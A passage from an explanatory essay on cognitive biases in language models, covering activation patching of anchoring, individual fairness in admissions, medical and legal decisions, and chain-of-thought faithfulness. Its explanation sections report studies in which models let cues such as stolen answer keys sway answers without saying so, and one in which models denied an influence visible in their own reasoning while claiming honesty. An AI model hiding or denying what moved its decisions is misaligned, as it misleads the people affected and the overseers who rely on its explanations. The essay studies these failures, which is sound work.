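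Activation patching tests a model's internal workings by replacing some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and answer. Suppose a model answers A to a question, but answers B when the user adds "I think the answer is B". A researcher records the activations from the run without this cue, then runs the model again with the cue, replacing one component's output with the recorded values. If the answer returns to A, the cue was affecting the answer at least partly through that component.

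A model has too many connections to test each one this way, so attribution patching estimates the results. It multiplies the difference in an activation between the two runs by the rate at which the answer's score changes with that activation. If an activation is 2.0 without the anchor and 2.5 with it, and the score falls by 0.4 for each unit, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.2. The estimate can be wrong when the score doesn't change in a straight line, so researchers patch the highest-ranked connections to check them.

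Owusu and colleagues used this method on their slot-machine questions. They compared each prompt with a version in which a string of Xs replaced the number, and measured how much the anchor reduced the correct answer's lead over the answer that matched the anchor. Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two thirds of the most important 5% of connections. The connections found with one kind of anchor also worked nearly as well for the other. Each model therefore seems to use one pathway for both kinds of anchor.

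Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most. In the pretrained Qwen model, keeping the top 5% of connections at their values from the run without a low anchor recovered 92% of the lost lead. The top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29% in the same test. The pathway was mostly in the middle and later layers of Qwen but in earlier layers of Llama, so there may be no single anchoring mechanism even among models of similar size.

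Gupta and colleagues found more overlap in the parts of a model that respond to different kinds of cue. They tested four: a user's suggestion, an invented earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label. They then patched attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens a model draws on. In three models, patching eight heads reversed between 69% and 92% of the answers that the cues had changed, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The effects of these cues, which researchers often treat as separate biases, therefore depended largely on the same heads.

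Those attention heads also responded to good advice. When Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma's attention to a user's suggestion to a tenth of its usual level, they removed about three quarters of the errors added by wrong suggestions and about three quarters of the benefit of correct ones. This supports the idea of general cue-following, in which a model uses the same process for helpful information and misleading hints. The evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, and the same heads had only a modest role when models answered freely.

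*CogBias* reports that biases also appear as separable directions in a model's activations, which developers might alter to reduce the biases. Classifiers that read these activations averaged 97.8% accuracy across four families of bias. However, a classifier can read information that the model doesn't use for its answer, and only an intervention such as patching can test whether the model uses it.

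### What a pathway shows about likeness to people

Researchers can locate the parts of a model that carry an anchor's effect without knowing what those parts compute. Step-by-step adjustment and a weighted average, the two anchoring processes described earlier, could produce the same map of important connections because both would send information about the anchor through the model. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look for the intermediate estimates that only step-by-step adjustment produces.

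The answer format could also explain the pattern. In Owusu and colleagues' questions, the anchor was always one of the nine options, so a model could favour that option simply because it matched a number earlier in the prompt, without forming an estimate. This would be quite different from starting at the anchor and adjusting too little, as a person might. Testing the same connections on questions with free numerical answers would help to rule out this kind of matching.

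The findings so far give some reason to doubt that the mechanisms are alike in people and models. If several biases with different names depend on the same attention heads, the categories used for human biases may not suit a model's behaviour. But nobody has mapped the steps behind anchoring in people in comparable detail, so the two processes can't be compared closely.

### Which explanations compete

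A model could pick up a bias in pretraining by copying biased human judgments or by learning to follow cues in general. In ordinary writing, a number mentioned early is usually related to a number mentioned later. A model that learned this regularity would be pulled towards a slot machine's number even if every author in its training text had reasoned perfectly. Anchoring could therefore come from human text without being a copy of human anchoring. Models with the same pretraining have similar bias profiles, which fits both explanations.

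Both accounts are compatible with a large role for post-training, which can activate, strengthen or suppress a tendency. The disagreement is over how much of the final pattern each stage determines. Pretraining mattered more than the choice of instructions in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has run the same swap with the training that produces reasoning models. The claim that reading in order makes position effects possible is compatible with all of these explanations. The stronger claim, that it forces large biases, competes with the others because it implies that training can't remove those biases, but the proofs don't support it.

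Different biases may also have different causes. Position effects need a model that is sensitive to order, while loss aversion is more plausibly copied from the training text, because so many texts describe it. A developer could test this by pretraining two small models on the same text, after removing every discussion of loss aversion from one copy. If both models had the same lambda (the weight given to losses relative to gains), the research literature could not be the source. A higher lambda in the model trained on the complete text would be much better evidence for a self-fulfilling prophecy than any experiment that puts the papers in the prompt.

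## Fairness: when the same case gets a different decision

Whatever causes these patterns, they affect people once a model helps to decide who gets a university place, a loan or an operation. The argument that this is unfair runs as follows:

1. Decision-makers should treat like cases alike.
2. Wording, order and stray numbers do not make two cases unlike.
3. Models respond to wording, order and stray numbers.
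4. So some people get a worse decision for no relevant reason.

Hardly anyone rejects the principle that like cases should be treated alike, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links to Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency". Experiments have already shown that models respond to anchors, framing and position. Whether these influences are irrelevant needs checking each time, because an earlier score or a colleague's opinion can be real evidence.

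A model's sensitivity to wording, order or numbers can favour one person over another only if these differ between them. If a university asks a model the same question about every applicant, the wording can change how many get in without favouring any of them. The order of the files can favour some applicants over others, because they can't all come first.

### Individual fairness

Computer scientists have a formal version of the principle, called individual fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define it for a procedure M that gives each person x a probability of each outcome, such as admission or rejection. Let d(x, y) be how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision, and let D be how much their probabilities differ. The procedure is fair if, for every pair of people,

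D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

The outcomes for two cases may differ no more than the cases themselves do. One way to measure D, the difference in outcomes, is to add up the differences in the probability of each outcome and halve the total. The applicant in the invented example had a 71% chance of admission with "passed 18 of 20 courses" in her file and a 54% chance with "failed 2 of 20". Her chances of admission and rejection each differ by 0.17, so D is ½(0.17 + 0.17), or 0.17.

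The difficult part is usually choosing d, the measure of how similar two people are. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether a physicist with average grades is closer to a historian with good grades or to a physicist with poor ones. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) calls the meaning of "similar" the obvious question that the definition raises. Dwork and colleagues describe justifying such a measure as one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They expect that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would often propose the measure, and they want it to be public.

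This difficulty doesn't arise with cognitive bias, because the two cases are the same person. The distance between a person and herself is 0 on any measure, so D must also be 0, and a D of 0.17 violates the condition. Dwork and colleagues apply the definition to real individuals, but a language model receives only a description, so the definition has to be adjusted to treat two descriptions of an applicant as the same case. This is reasonable only if both descriptions contain the same information.

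The condition applies to people's chances, not their results. If two identical applicants each have a 60% chance of getting in, the procedure is fair by this definition even if only one of them does. The condition therefore allows the randomness of sampling, but not a change of wording that lowers an applicant's chance from 71% to 54%.

### The admissions experiments

*Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of such effects on decisions about people, and the source of the phrase "functionally resemble". It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 13,465 prompts about students, who were invented so that the models could not have seen the cases in training. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the design of the tests still matters.

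In the framing test, each prompt described one applicant's degree, grades and test scores, and gave an admission rate of about 30%. The question that followed was either whether the model would admit the student or whether it would reject them.

| Share of applicants admitted | Asked whether to admit | Asked whether to reject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.5% | 78.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.2% | 6.2% |
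| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-4 admitted more than twice as many applicants when asked whether to reject them as when asked whether to admit them. Llama 2 7B rejected nearly everyone, which makes it look almost perfectly consistent, but Echterhoff and colleagues count this as a failure to follow instructions.

A habit of answering "no" could produce GPT-4's numbers, since "no" means rejection after one question and admission after the other. Suppose GPT-4 gave the negative answer automatically for a share h of applicants, judged the rest on their files, and admitted a share m of those. Then:

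admission rate when asked whether to admit = (1 − h)m = 37.5%

admission rate when asked whether to reject = h + (1 − h)m = 78.0%

Subtracting the first line from the second gives h = 40.5%, which makes m about 63%. With these values, the habit could explain the whole gap. But this isn't evidence that GPT-4 had the habit, because suitable values of h and m exist for any pair of rates in which the second is higher.

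Some evidence counts against this explanation. In the sample prompt that Echterhoff and colleagues publish, the model had to reply with one word, "admit" or "reject", so a preference for the word "no" can't explain its answers. A tendency to turn down whatever the question proposes still could, but then GPT-4 should admit about 63% of applicants when the question proposes nothing. When the question was reworded to something like "What is your decision for this applicant?", it admitted only 27% or 28%. The comparison is rough because the rewording also changed other parts of the prompt, but it suggests that asking about rejection made GPT-4 unusually lenient. The same explanation would also require GPT-3.5 to have the opposite tendency, to answer "yes".

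How unfair this is depends on who writes the question. A university that always asked GPT-4 whether to reject an applicant would be lenient towards everyone. But if each admissions officer wrote their own question, one applicant could have a 37.5% chance of admission and an identical applicant a 78% chance.

In another test, models answered whether an applicant was good at maths, with only the applicant's sex changed in the file. Llama 2 7B answered yes for 25.7% of female applicants and 57.8% of male ones. Echterhoff and colleagues treat this difference as a cognitive bias called group attribution, but it is a societal bias because the applicant's sex triggers it. GPT-4's rates were close, at 36.5% for women and 34.5% for men.

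The status quo test had a professor choose one of four students for a lab. Some prompts added that the professor had already worked with student A during a summer internship. A person with status quo bias would favour student A, but every model except GPT-4 chose A less often when the prompt included this. The added sentence may be relevant, however. A reader might count the experience in A's favour, or might wonder why the professor had nothing good to say about it. The models also tended to prefer the first two students on the list to the last two, although every student appeared in every position.

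### Measuring the effect of order

An admissions officer who has just rejected ten students in a row might be more willing to accept the eleventh. Echterhoff and colleagues looked for similar effects in a model by showing it students one at a time in a single conversation, with its earlier decisions still in the prompt, then repeating this with the same students in different orders. They call the effect anchoring, though the influence comes from earlier decisions rather than from a number.

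Their score compares each student's admission rate across the different orders, s, with the overall admission rate, r. They define it as a distance between two probability distributions, divided by its largest possible value:

√[(s − r)² + ((1 − s) − (1 − r))²] / √2

The two squared terms are equal, so this simplifies to |s − r|, the gap between the student's rate and the overall rate. The final score is the average gap over all students. If a model ignores the files and admits students at random, every student's rate will be close to r and the score will be close to 0. Echterhoff and colleagues read a high score as a sign of confident decisions.

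But the score also depends on how many students get in. A perfectly consistent model always admits the same students, so s is 1 for a share r of them and 0 for the rest. The gap is 1 − r for those it admits and r for those it rejects, and the average is

r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r)

A perfectly consistent model that admits a share r of students scores 2r(1 − r), which is 0.50 if it admits half of them, 0.42 if it admits 30% and 0.18 if it admits 10%. Two perfectly consistent models can therefore get different scores because they admit different shares of students. GPT-4's score of 0.25 could come from a perfectly consistent model that admits about 15% of students or from a rather inconsistent one that admits 30%. The main results give the scores without r, so they can't be used to rank the models by consistency. Dividing each score by 2r(1 − r) would fix this, because every perfectly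 consistent model would then score 1.

Some sensitivity to order may also be reasonable. If a model has read that 30% of students get in and has just admitted three in a row, it might become stricter to stay near that figure. The fourth student would still have grounds for complaint, but the fault would lie in judging applicants one at a time against a quota. The university could instead have the model rate each file in a separate conversation and compare the ratings at the end.

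### Rewriting the question

Echterhoff and colleagues tried four remedies. They added a warning to the prompt ("Be mindful to not be biased by cognitive bias"), showed the model one example of good or bad behaviour, or showed it one of each. In the fourth, which they call selfhelp, the model rewrites the prompt so that a reviewer would not be biased, then answers the new version.

| GPT-4's admission rates | Asked whether to admit | Asked whether to reject | Gap |
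|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 37.5% | 78.0% | 40.5 points |
| Warning | 36.0% | 83.0% | 47.0 points |
| One example | 42.5% | 83.5% | 41.0 points |
| Good and bad examples | 37.0% | 94.0% | 57.0 points |
| Rewriting | 27.0% | 28.0% | 1.0 point |

The warning and the examples left the trigger in the prompt, and the gap stayed the same or grew. Rewriting the prompt removed the trigger and gave both versions much the same neutral question, which nearly closed the gap.

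This doesn't show that GPT-4's decisions improved. It admitted fewer applicants than under either original question, and the test didn't measure whether they were the right ones. Nearly equal admission rates can also hide individual decisions that changed in opposite directions. A model allowed to rewrite a file can also drop facts from it. In one published example, GPT-4 removed the applicant's sex, as intended, but also her home country.

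The weaker models benefited less. GPT-3.5's gap went from 16.5 points to 8 points in the other direction. Llama 2 7B's gap between men and women fell from 32.1 points to 0.4, but the model now called fewer than 8% of either group good at maths.

Rewriting the prompt can't remove the effect of order, because the model's own earlier decisions cause it. Echterhoff and colleagues instead showed each model all the students and its decisions at the end, and let it change any that might be biased. GPT-4 changed 17.5% of them and Llama 2 13B changed 52.1%. When a model reverses half its decisions on review, it is more likely that its judgments of the students were unstable than that it was correcting bias.

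### Patients and defendants

A patient harmed by an inconsistent medical answer may never learn that there was another one. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, tested ten biases in medical advice by writing two versions of a short case for each. They had GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answer as invented clinicians. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that the 500 invented clinicians differed in specialty, experience, sex and location, and that GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten tests.

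| What changed in the case | What GPT-4 did | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival or death statistics for lung cancer surgery | Recommended surgery | 75% | 12% |
| Case opened with coughing blood or with chronic lung disease | Listed a blood clot in the lung as a possibility | 100% | 26% |
| Patient later died or recovered | Called the same emergency treatment inappropriate | 85% | 0% |
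| High or low prevalence of a virus | Interpreted a positive test correctly | 94% | 93% |

The framing gap for surgery was 63 percentage points for GPT-4, compared with 34 among physicians in earlier research. Part of that difference may come from the method, because varying the characteristics of the invented clinicians barely changed GPT-4's answers. Its 500 answers are therefore more like repeated answers from one doctor than answers from 500 different doctors. Gemini showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and some of its biases ran in the opposite direction from people's. A patient's chance of being recommended surgery would therefore have depended on how the statistics were worded and which model the clinic used.

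Nobody knows which recommendation was right in these cases, but *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,273 medical exam questions with known answers, adding a sentence to each that pointed to a wrong answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 62.7% when the sentence said that doctors most often choose the wrong diagnosis in such cases. GPT-3.5's fell from 49.7% to 23.9% when the sentence said that most colleagues believed the wrong answer. A doctor would have some reason to listen to colleagues, so these cues are more relevant than a change of wording. In another version, though, the sentence said only that the patient was convinced of a diagnosis. With that cue, two patients with the same illness could get different diagnoses because one of them had been reading about it.

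Newer models are still sensitive to wording when they give advice. When Zhang and colleagues asked about health, finance, careers and legal disputes, stating the same odds as a chance of failure instead of a chance of success changed GPT-4o mini's advice in 63% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 23%. Three people rated some of the answers without knowing which wording had produced them, and judged the answers to failure-worded questions more directive (3.55 versus 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 5). The wording changed the models' own risk ratings most when the chance of success was 20%. If that holds outside the test, people with the worst prospects get the least consistent advice.

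In a well-known 2006 experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues, legal professionals rolled two dice before recommending a sentence for a shoplifter. The recommended sentences averaged 5.28 months after a total of 3 and 7.81 months after a total of 9, a difference of 2.53 months. Imperatrice and colleagues adapted the experiment for Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities over fixed options. With the same two totals, the sentences implied by Jev's probabilities averaged 6.25 and 6.55 months, a difference of 0.30 months, or about nine days.

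Jev's effect was roughly an eighth of the human one, but the formats differed. Jev spread its probabilities over a scale from 3 to 9 months, and the researchers calculated a sentence from them, which may make the effect look smaller than it would in a free choice. Small shifts can also matter a great deal near a cut-off. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A drop from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though the same option still has the highest probability.

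The same study shows why a check for unfairness between groups would miss this. Jev recommended car prices to buyers whose names or descriptions indicated different ethnic groups and sexes. The only difference between ethnic groups that was clearly more than chance was $12.30, on a scale that spanned $2,145. But when Jev chose between two safety programmes, it picked the one that prevented more harm in 99.6% of runs with the options in one order and in 65.6% with the order reversed.

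### An effect that can hit anyone

One objection is that such effects discriminate against nobody, because anyone might get the unlucky wording. The formal definition of individual fairness gives this some support, since Dwork and colleagues note that a procedure that gives everyone the same probabilities always meets it. Suppose the university tossed a coin for each file to choose between "passed 18 of 20 courses" and "failed 2 of 20". Before the toss, every applicant like the one in the example would have the same chance, (71% + 54%)/2 or 62.5%, so the procedure would satisfy the definition.

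Real triggers are rarely assigned at random, however. The wording of a file depends on who wrote it, and a school that pays for professional advice can learn which phrases help. Files may be in alphabetical order or in order of application date. An applicant whose surname begins with A would come early at every university that sorts by surname, and if some surnames are more common in one ethnic group, the order effect could become a difference between groups.

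Applicants would have grounds to complain even if the effect of wording were as random as a lottery. People accept lotteries when there are too few places for equally good candidates and everyone knows that chance will decide. In the admissions example, however, the university says that it is judging merit, and a weaker applicant with lucky wording could beat a stronger one. Individual fairness doesn't rule this out, because it limits how differently the procedure treats people but doesn't require that better applicants do better. The objection is therefore right that this needn't be discrimination, but the university still couldn't give the stronger applicant a good reason for the decision.

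### The comparison with human deciders

People are inconsistent too, and a model might do better. The strongest evidence for models concerns accuracy. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. The physicians were generalists, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), and specialists would normally handle cases this hard. Even so, a gap this large is a strong reason to let patients benefit from the system.

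Accuracy doesn't show whether the system treats similar patients the same way. Suppose it is right in 83% of cases under each of two wordings. Whenever its diagnosis changes with the wording, at least one of the two diagnoses is wrong, so the diagnosis can change in at most 34% of cases (17% + 17%). It could change in none, if the system made the same mistakes under both wordings. For a physician who is right 36% of the time under each wording, the error rates add up to 128%, so this calculation sets no limit.

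High accuracy thus limits how inconsistent a model can be, but that limit can be quite high. The limit also applies only where there is a right answer, and reasonable people may disagree about whom to admit or whether to operate. Consistency guarantees even less about accuracy. Llama 2 7B, for example, was consistent because it rejected almost everybody. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that advice can be stable and still inappropriate.

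A model can be more accurate than doctors but less consistent. NEJM Clinician (2024) reports a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians, whether or not the physicians used it. In Wang and Redelmeier's surgery case, the wording shifted GPT-4's answers almost twice as much as it had shifted physicians' answers. On the virus test, GPT-4 handled prevalence much better than clinicians usually do, and Jev was less affected by dice than legal professionals were. Neither models nor people did better in all of these comparisons. To find out which is fairer for its own decisions, a hospital or court would have to give the same cases, with the same triggers, to the current model and to the people who decide now.

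Fairness also depends on how far mistakes repeat. Suppose an unlucky phrase in an applicant's file gives her an even chance of rejection by any one admissions officer. If she applies to five universities and the officers decide independently, the chance that all five reject her is about 3%. If all five use the same model with the same settings, and the phrase tips it towards rejection, all five may reject her. But a university can test a model on thousands of paired prompts before using it and correct a fault for every later applicant, which it can't do with an admissions officer.

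Many institutions will use a model to advise people rather than replace them, as Echterhoff and colleagues recommend for high-stakes decisions. This doesn't automatically combine the strengths of both. In the trial that NEJM Clinician describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 diagnosed no better than those without it. In an editorial on Wang and Redelmeier's study, Zwaan advises clinicians to try to refute a model's hypotheses rather than confirm them. In the surgery case, a clinician could do this by restating the death rate as a survival rate and asking again.

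## Explanation: whether the stated reasons name what moved the answer

People often give reasons for their choices that leave out what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who examined four identical pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people usually explain their behaviour by working out what could plausibly have caused it, not by observing the cause.

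*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) points out that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. It can sound reasonable to the reader without naming what made the difference to the answer. The shoppers' explanations were plausible but not faithful.

A language model could easily do the same. When a user asks it to justify a rejection, it writes text that is likely to come after the file and the decision, and rejections in its training text usually cite grades or debts, not phrasing. It doesn't rerun the case with other wording to see whether the decision changes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that asking for one may influence the decision itself.

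### Causes and justifications

The worry about fairness and explanation runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a decision should name what made the difference to it.
2. Sometimes the wording, a stray number or the order of the options made the difference.
3. The model's stated reasons leave that out.
4. So the reasons mislead the person affected, who can't contest the decision on the ground that matters.

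Some people would say that an explanation only needs to justify a decision, and that the decision's causes don't matter if the stated reasons are good enough to support it. For example, a party that loses in court appeals against the reasons in the written judgment, and nobody investigates whether hunger affected the judge's decision.

This reply works when the stated reasons would have led to the same decision anyway. It works less well for the applicant in the invented admissions example, who had a 71% chance of admission if her file said "passed 18 of 20 courses" and a 54% chance if it said "failed 2 of 20". Suppose her file used the second wording and her rejection letter cites the two failed courses. Those failures might justify rejecting her, but they can't explain why she had a worse chance than an identical applicant whose file used the first. The letter isn't false, since she would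 probably have done better with no failures, but it leaves out the effect of the wording, which is the only influence on the decision that she could call irrelevant.

However, nobody can be certain that the wording caused her rejection. The model rejects her 29% of the time under one wording and 46% under the other. So the wording caused at least 17 of every 46 rejections under the worse wording, or 37%, and the rest might have happened anyway. An honest letter could say only that the wording made rejection more likely.

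### The cue-mention test

To find out whether models' reasons omit such influences, researchers usually add a misleading cue to a multiple-choice question, as Gupta and colleagues did. The cue might be a professor's incorrect opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue. They ignore cases where the model doesn't switch, because there is no influence to report.

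Miles Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, early chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers systematically influenced the models, but that the models' reasoning didn't mention these cues. Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models used six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it switched its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer, so the length of the reasoning doesn't show that it is complete.

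Young gave 498 questions with similar cues to 12 open reasoning models. Overall acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. To measure acknowledgement, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Separately, a program searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Cue | Switches | Acknowledged (Claude's judgement) | Acknowledged (phrase search and panel) |
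|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in hidden-looking data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading software expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result for the professor's opinion depends heavily on the measure. A phrase search counts any remark about what the professor believes, even if the model then presents its answer as independent reasoning. The form of the cue also affects scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, a difference Young attributes partly to more explicit cues.

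Some switches may also have nothing to do with the cue. A model without a stable choice can pick the suggested option by chance, and an explanation that leaves out the cue is then accurate. Young also tried simply moving the target to the top of the list, which produced 186 switches in the same number of runs. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row happened by chance, and none of their explanations mentioned the cue, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

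An applicant usually sees only a model's final answer, not its reasoning. Young's keyword searches found an acknowledgement of the cue in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the reasoning mentioned the cue and the answer omitted it in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. The company that runs a model may therefore have evidence, unseen by the applicant, that a cue influenced the answer.

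### Subtler influences and newer models

Most influences on real decisions arrive inside documents, not as blunt hints. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, for example political ones. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. All 15 models were less likely to state that they were tailoring the answer when they had to infer the preference. They were also less likely to state it when the information came from a software tool than when it came in the user's message. The share of answers that followed the preference without saying so was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher when the information came from a tool. A model that retrieves a loan file from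 a database would receive it in much the same way.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested numerical anchors by adding an irrelevant number to 500 school maths problems, such as a nearby sign showing 72 when the answer was 71. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged the number, typically as irrelevant, in 58.8% of its solutions, and GPT-4o did so in 3.8%. But the anchor turned a right answer into a wrong one in only five problems for each model, so most of the solutions that didn't flag it had no influence to report. Claude flagged the anchor in one of its five, and GPT-4o in none. When the anchor caused the error, a solution that calls it irrelevant misstates its influence.

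Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) note in *Value Leakage* that the newest models often ignore simple hints. They tested a less obvious influence, a model's apparent preference for one outcome over another. In one test, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet that commits the user to donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Another version swaps the causes. The threshold could act as an anchor, but it is the same in both versions, so anchoring can't explain a difference between them.

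Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the side of the threshold that helped the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. Gemini often admitted in its reasoning that it was taking the threshold into account, while Claude models often denied it. In one run, where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million, called 48 million "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed", and finished at 36 million. Betley and colleagues mostly saw summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, but Claude Opus 4.8 also typically claimed to be honest in its full reasoning.

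This looks more like motivated reasoning than framing or anchoring, so it is indirect evidence about how these models would explain those effects. But it shows that a recent model can deny an influence that is visible in its own written reasoning.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can omit a cue without being unfaithful, because an explanation compresses a vast computation into a few sentences and has to leave things out. They had three small models explain the same answers many times and estimated the chance that at least one explanation in a batch mentioned the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, 16 attempts raised this chance to nearly 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, but it stayed below 50% for the other two models. More attempts hardly raised the chance when the cue was in metadata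 or in marks beside the answers. They take the rise as a sign that many explanations are merely incomplete.

Part of that rise comes simply from drawing more explanations. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. But a rejected applicant receives only one explanation, and at that rate it would omit the cue 87% of the time. Calling the explanation incomplete is a milder criticism of the model, but it doesn't help the applicant if the missing part is what she could have contested.

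Zaman and Srivastava also found that a cue can influence an answer through the model's reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the cue. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to focus on the evidence for option C, and that evidence might then determine the answer. The stated reasons would be real causes of the answer, but the model would have given different reasons without the professor's opinion.

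*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had some models predict another model's behaviour with and without its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. An explanation can improve predictions and still omit a bias. One that correctly cites income and debt as reasons will help to predict most loan decisions, even if the tone of the application changes a few per cent of them.

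### What paired prompts reveal

A paired-prompt test can find such an influence without relying on the model's own explanation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version for hiring, loans and university admissions, applied to seven models. A language model reads a few files, suggests features that might affect the decision, and then writes two versions of each of many files, differing in one feature. The researchers count how many decisions flip and check how often the tested model's stated reasons in those cases cite the feature.

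Suppose a lender tests 2,500 applications, each in a formal and an informal version. The model approves 200 of them only in the formal version and 90 only in the informal one. If tone had no effect, these 290 applications would split about evenly, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a split of 200 to 90. The net effect is (200 − 90)/2,500, or 4.4 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues call such an effect an unverbalised bias if the model's stated reasons mention tone in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They found an effect of this size for formal tone in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model.

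Their clearest example is a societal bias involving religion. Adding a sentence about a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 3.7 points, but Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair, Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would pass as a justification on its own, and the fault is visible only when the two are compared.

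*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies models that rank summaries, proposes that a model's decision and its stated reasons should both stay the same when an irrelevant cue changes. If only the reasons change, that is still a warning that they depend on the cue.

A model's stated reasons may mention a feature without disclosing that it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast's output mentioned applicants' demographics much more often than the other models' did, sometimes adding that they were irrelevant to the loan. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a remark as disclosure, but by Betley and colleagues' standard it would be a denial if the demographics had influenced the decision.

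Paired prompts measure an influence across many cases but can't prove what happened in any one of them. They also test only the features that somebody thinks to vary. Tracing an anchor through a model's components could add detail, but neither a bank that rents a closed model nor its customers can do that.

### What the law asks for

American law comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons on request, if it hasn't already done so. Telling the applicant that their credit score was too low isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender that copies a model's own account of its decision into a refusal letter could therefore break the rule unknowingly if that account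 is inaccurate.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that data protection law entitles people in this position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company might comply by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result.

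This resembles a paired-prompt test, but it can miss cognitive biases. "Passed 18 of 20 courses" and "failed 2 of 20" describe the same personal data. A company could follow the court's suggestion by reporting what would happen if the applicant had failed no courses, and never discover that the wording affected the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision that seriously affects them rests on the output of certain high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

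It is unclear when people can start using this right. The EU has moved the high-risk deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, FinTech Global reports in *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the new date, 2 December 2027, applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its original date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. But the postponed sections contain the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right doesn't apply to any system until that rule takes effect.

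### Whether human review repairs the problem

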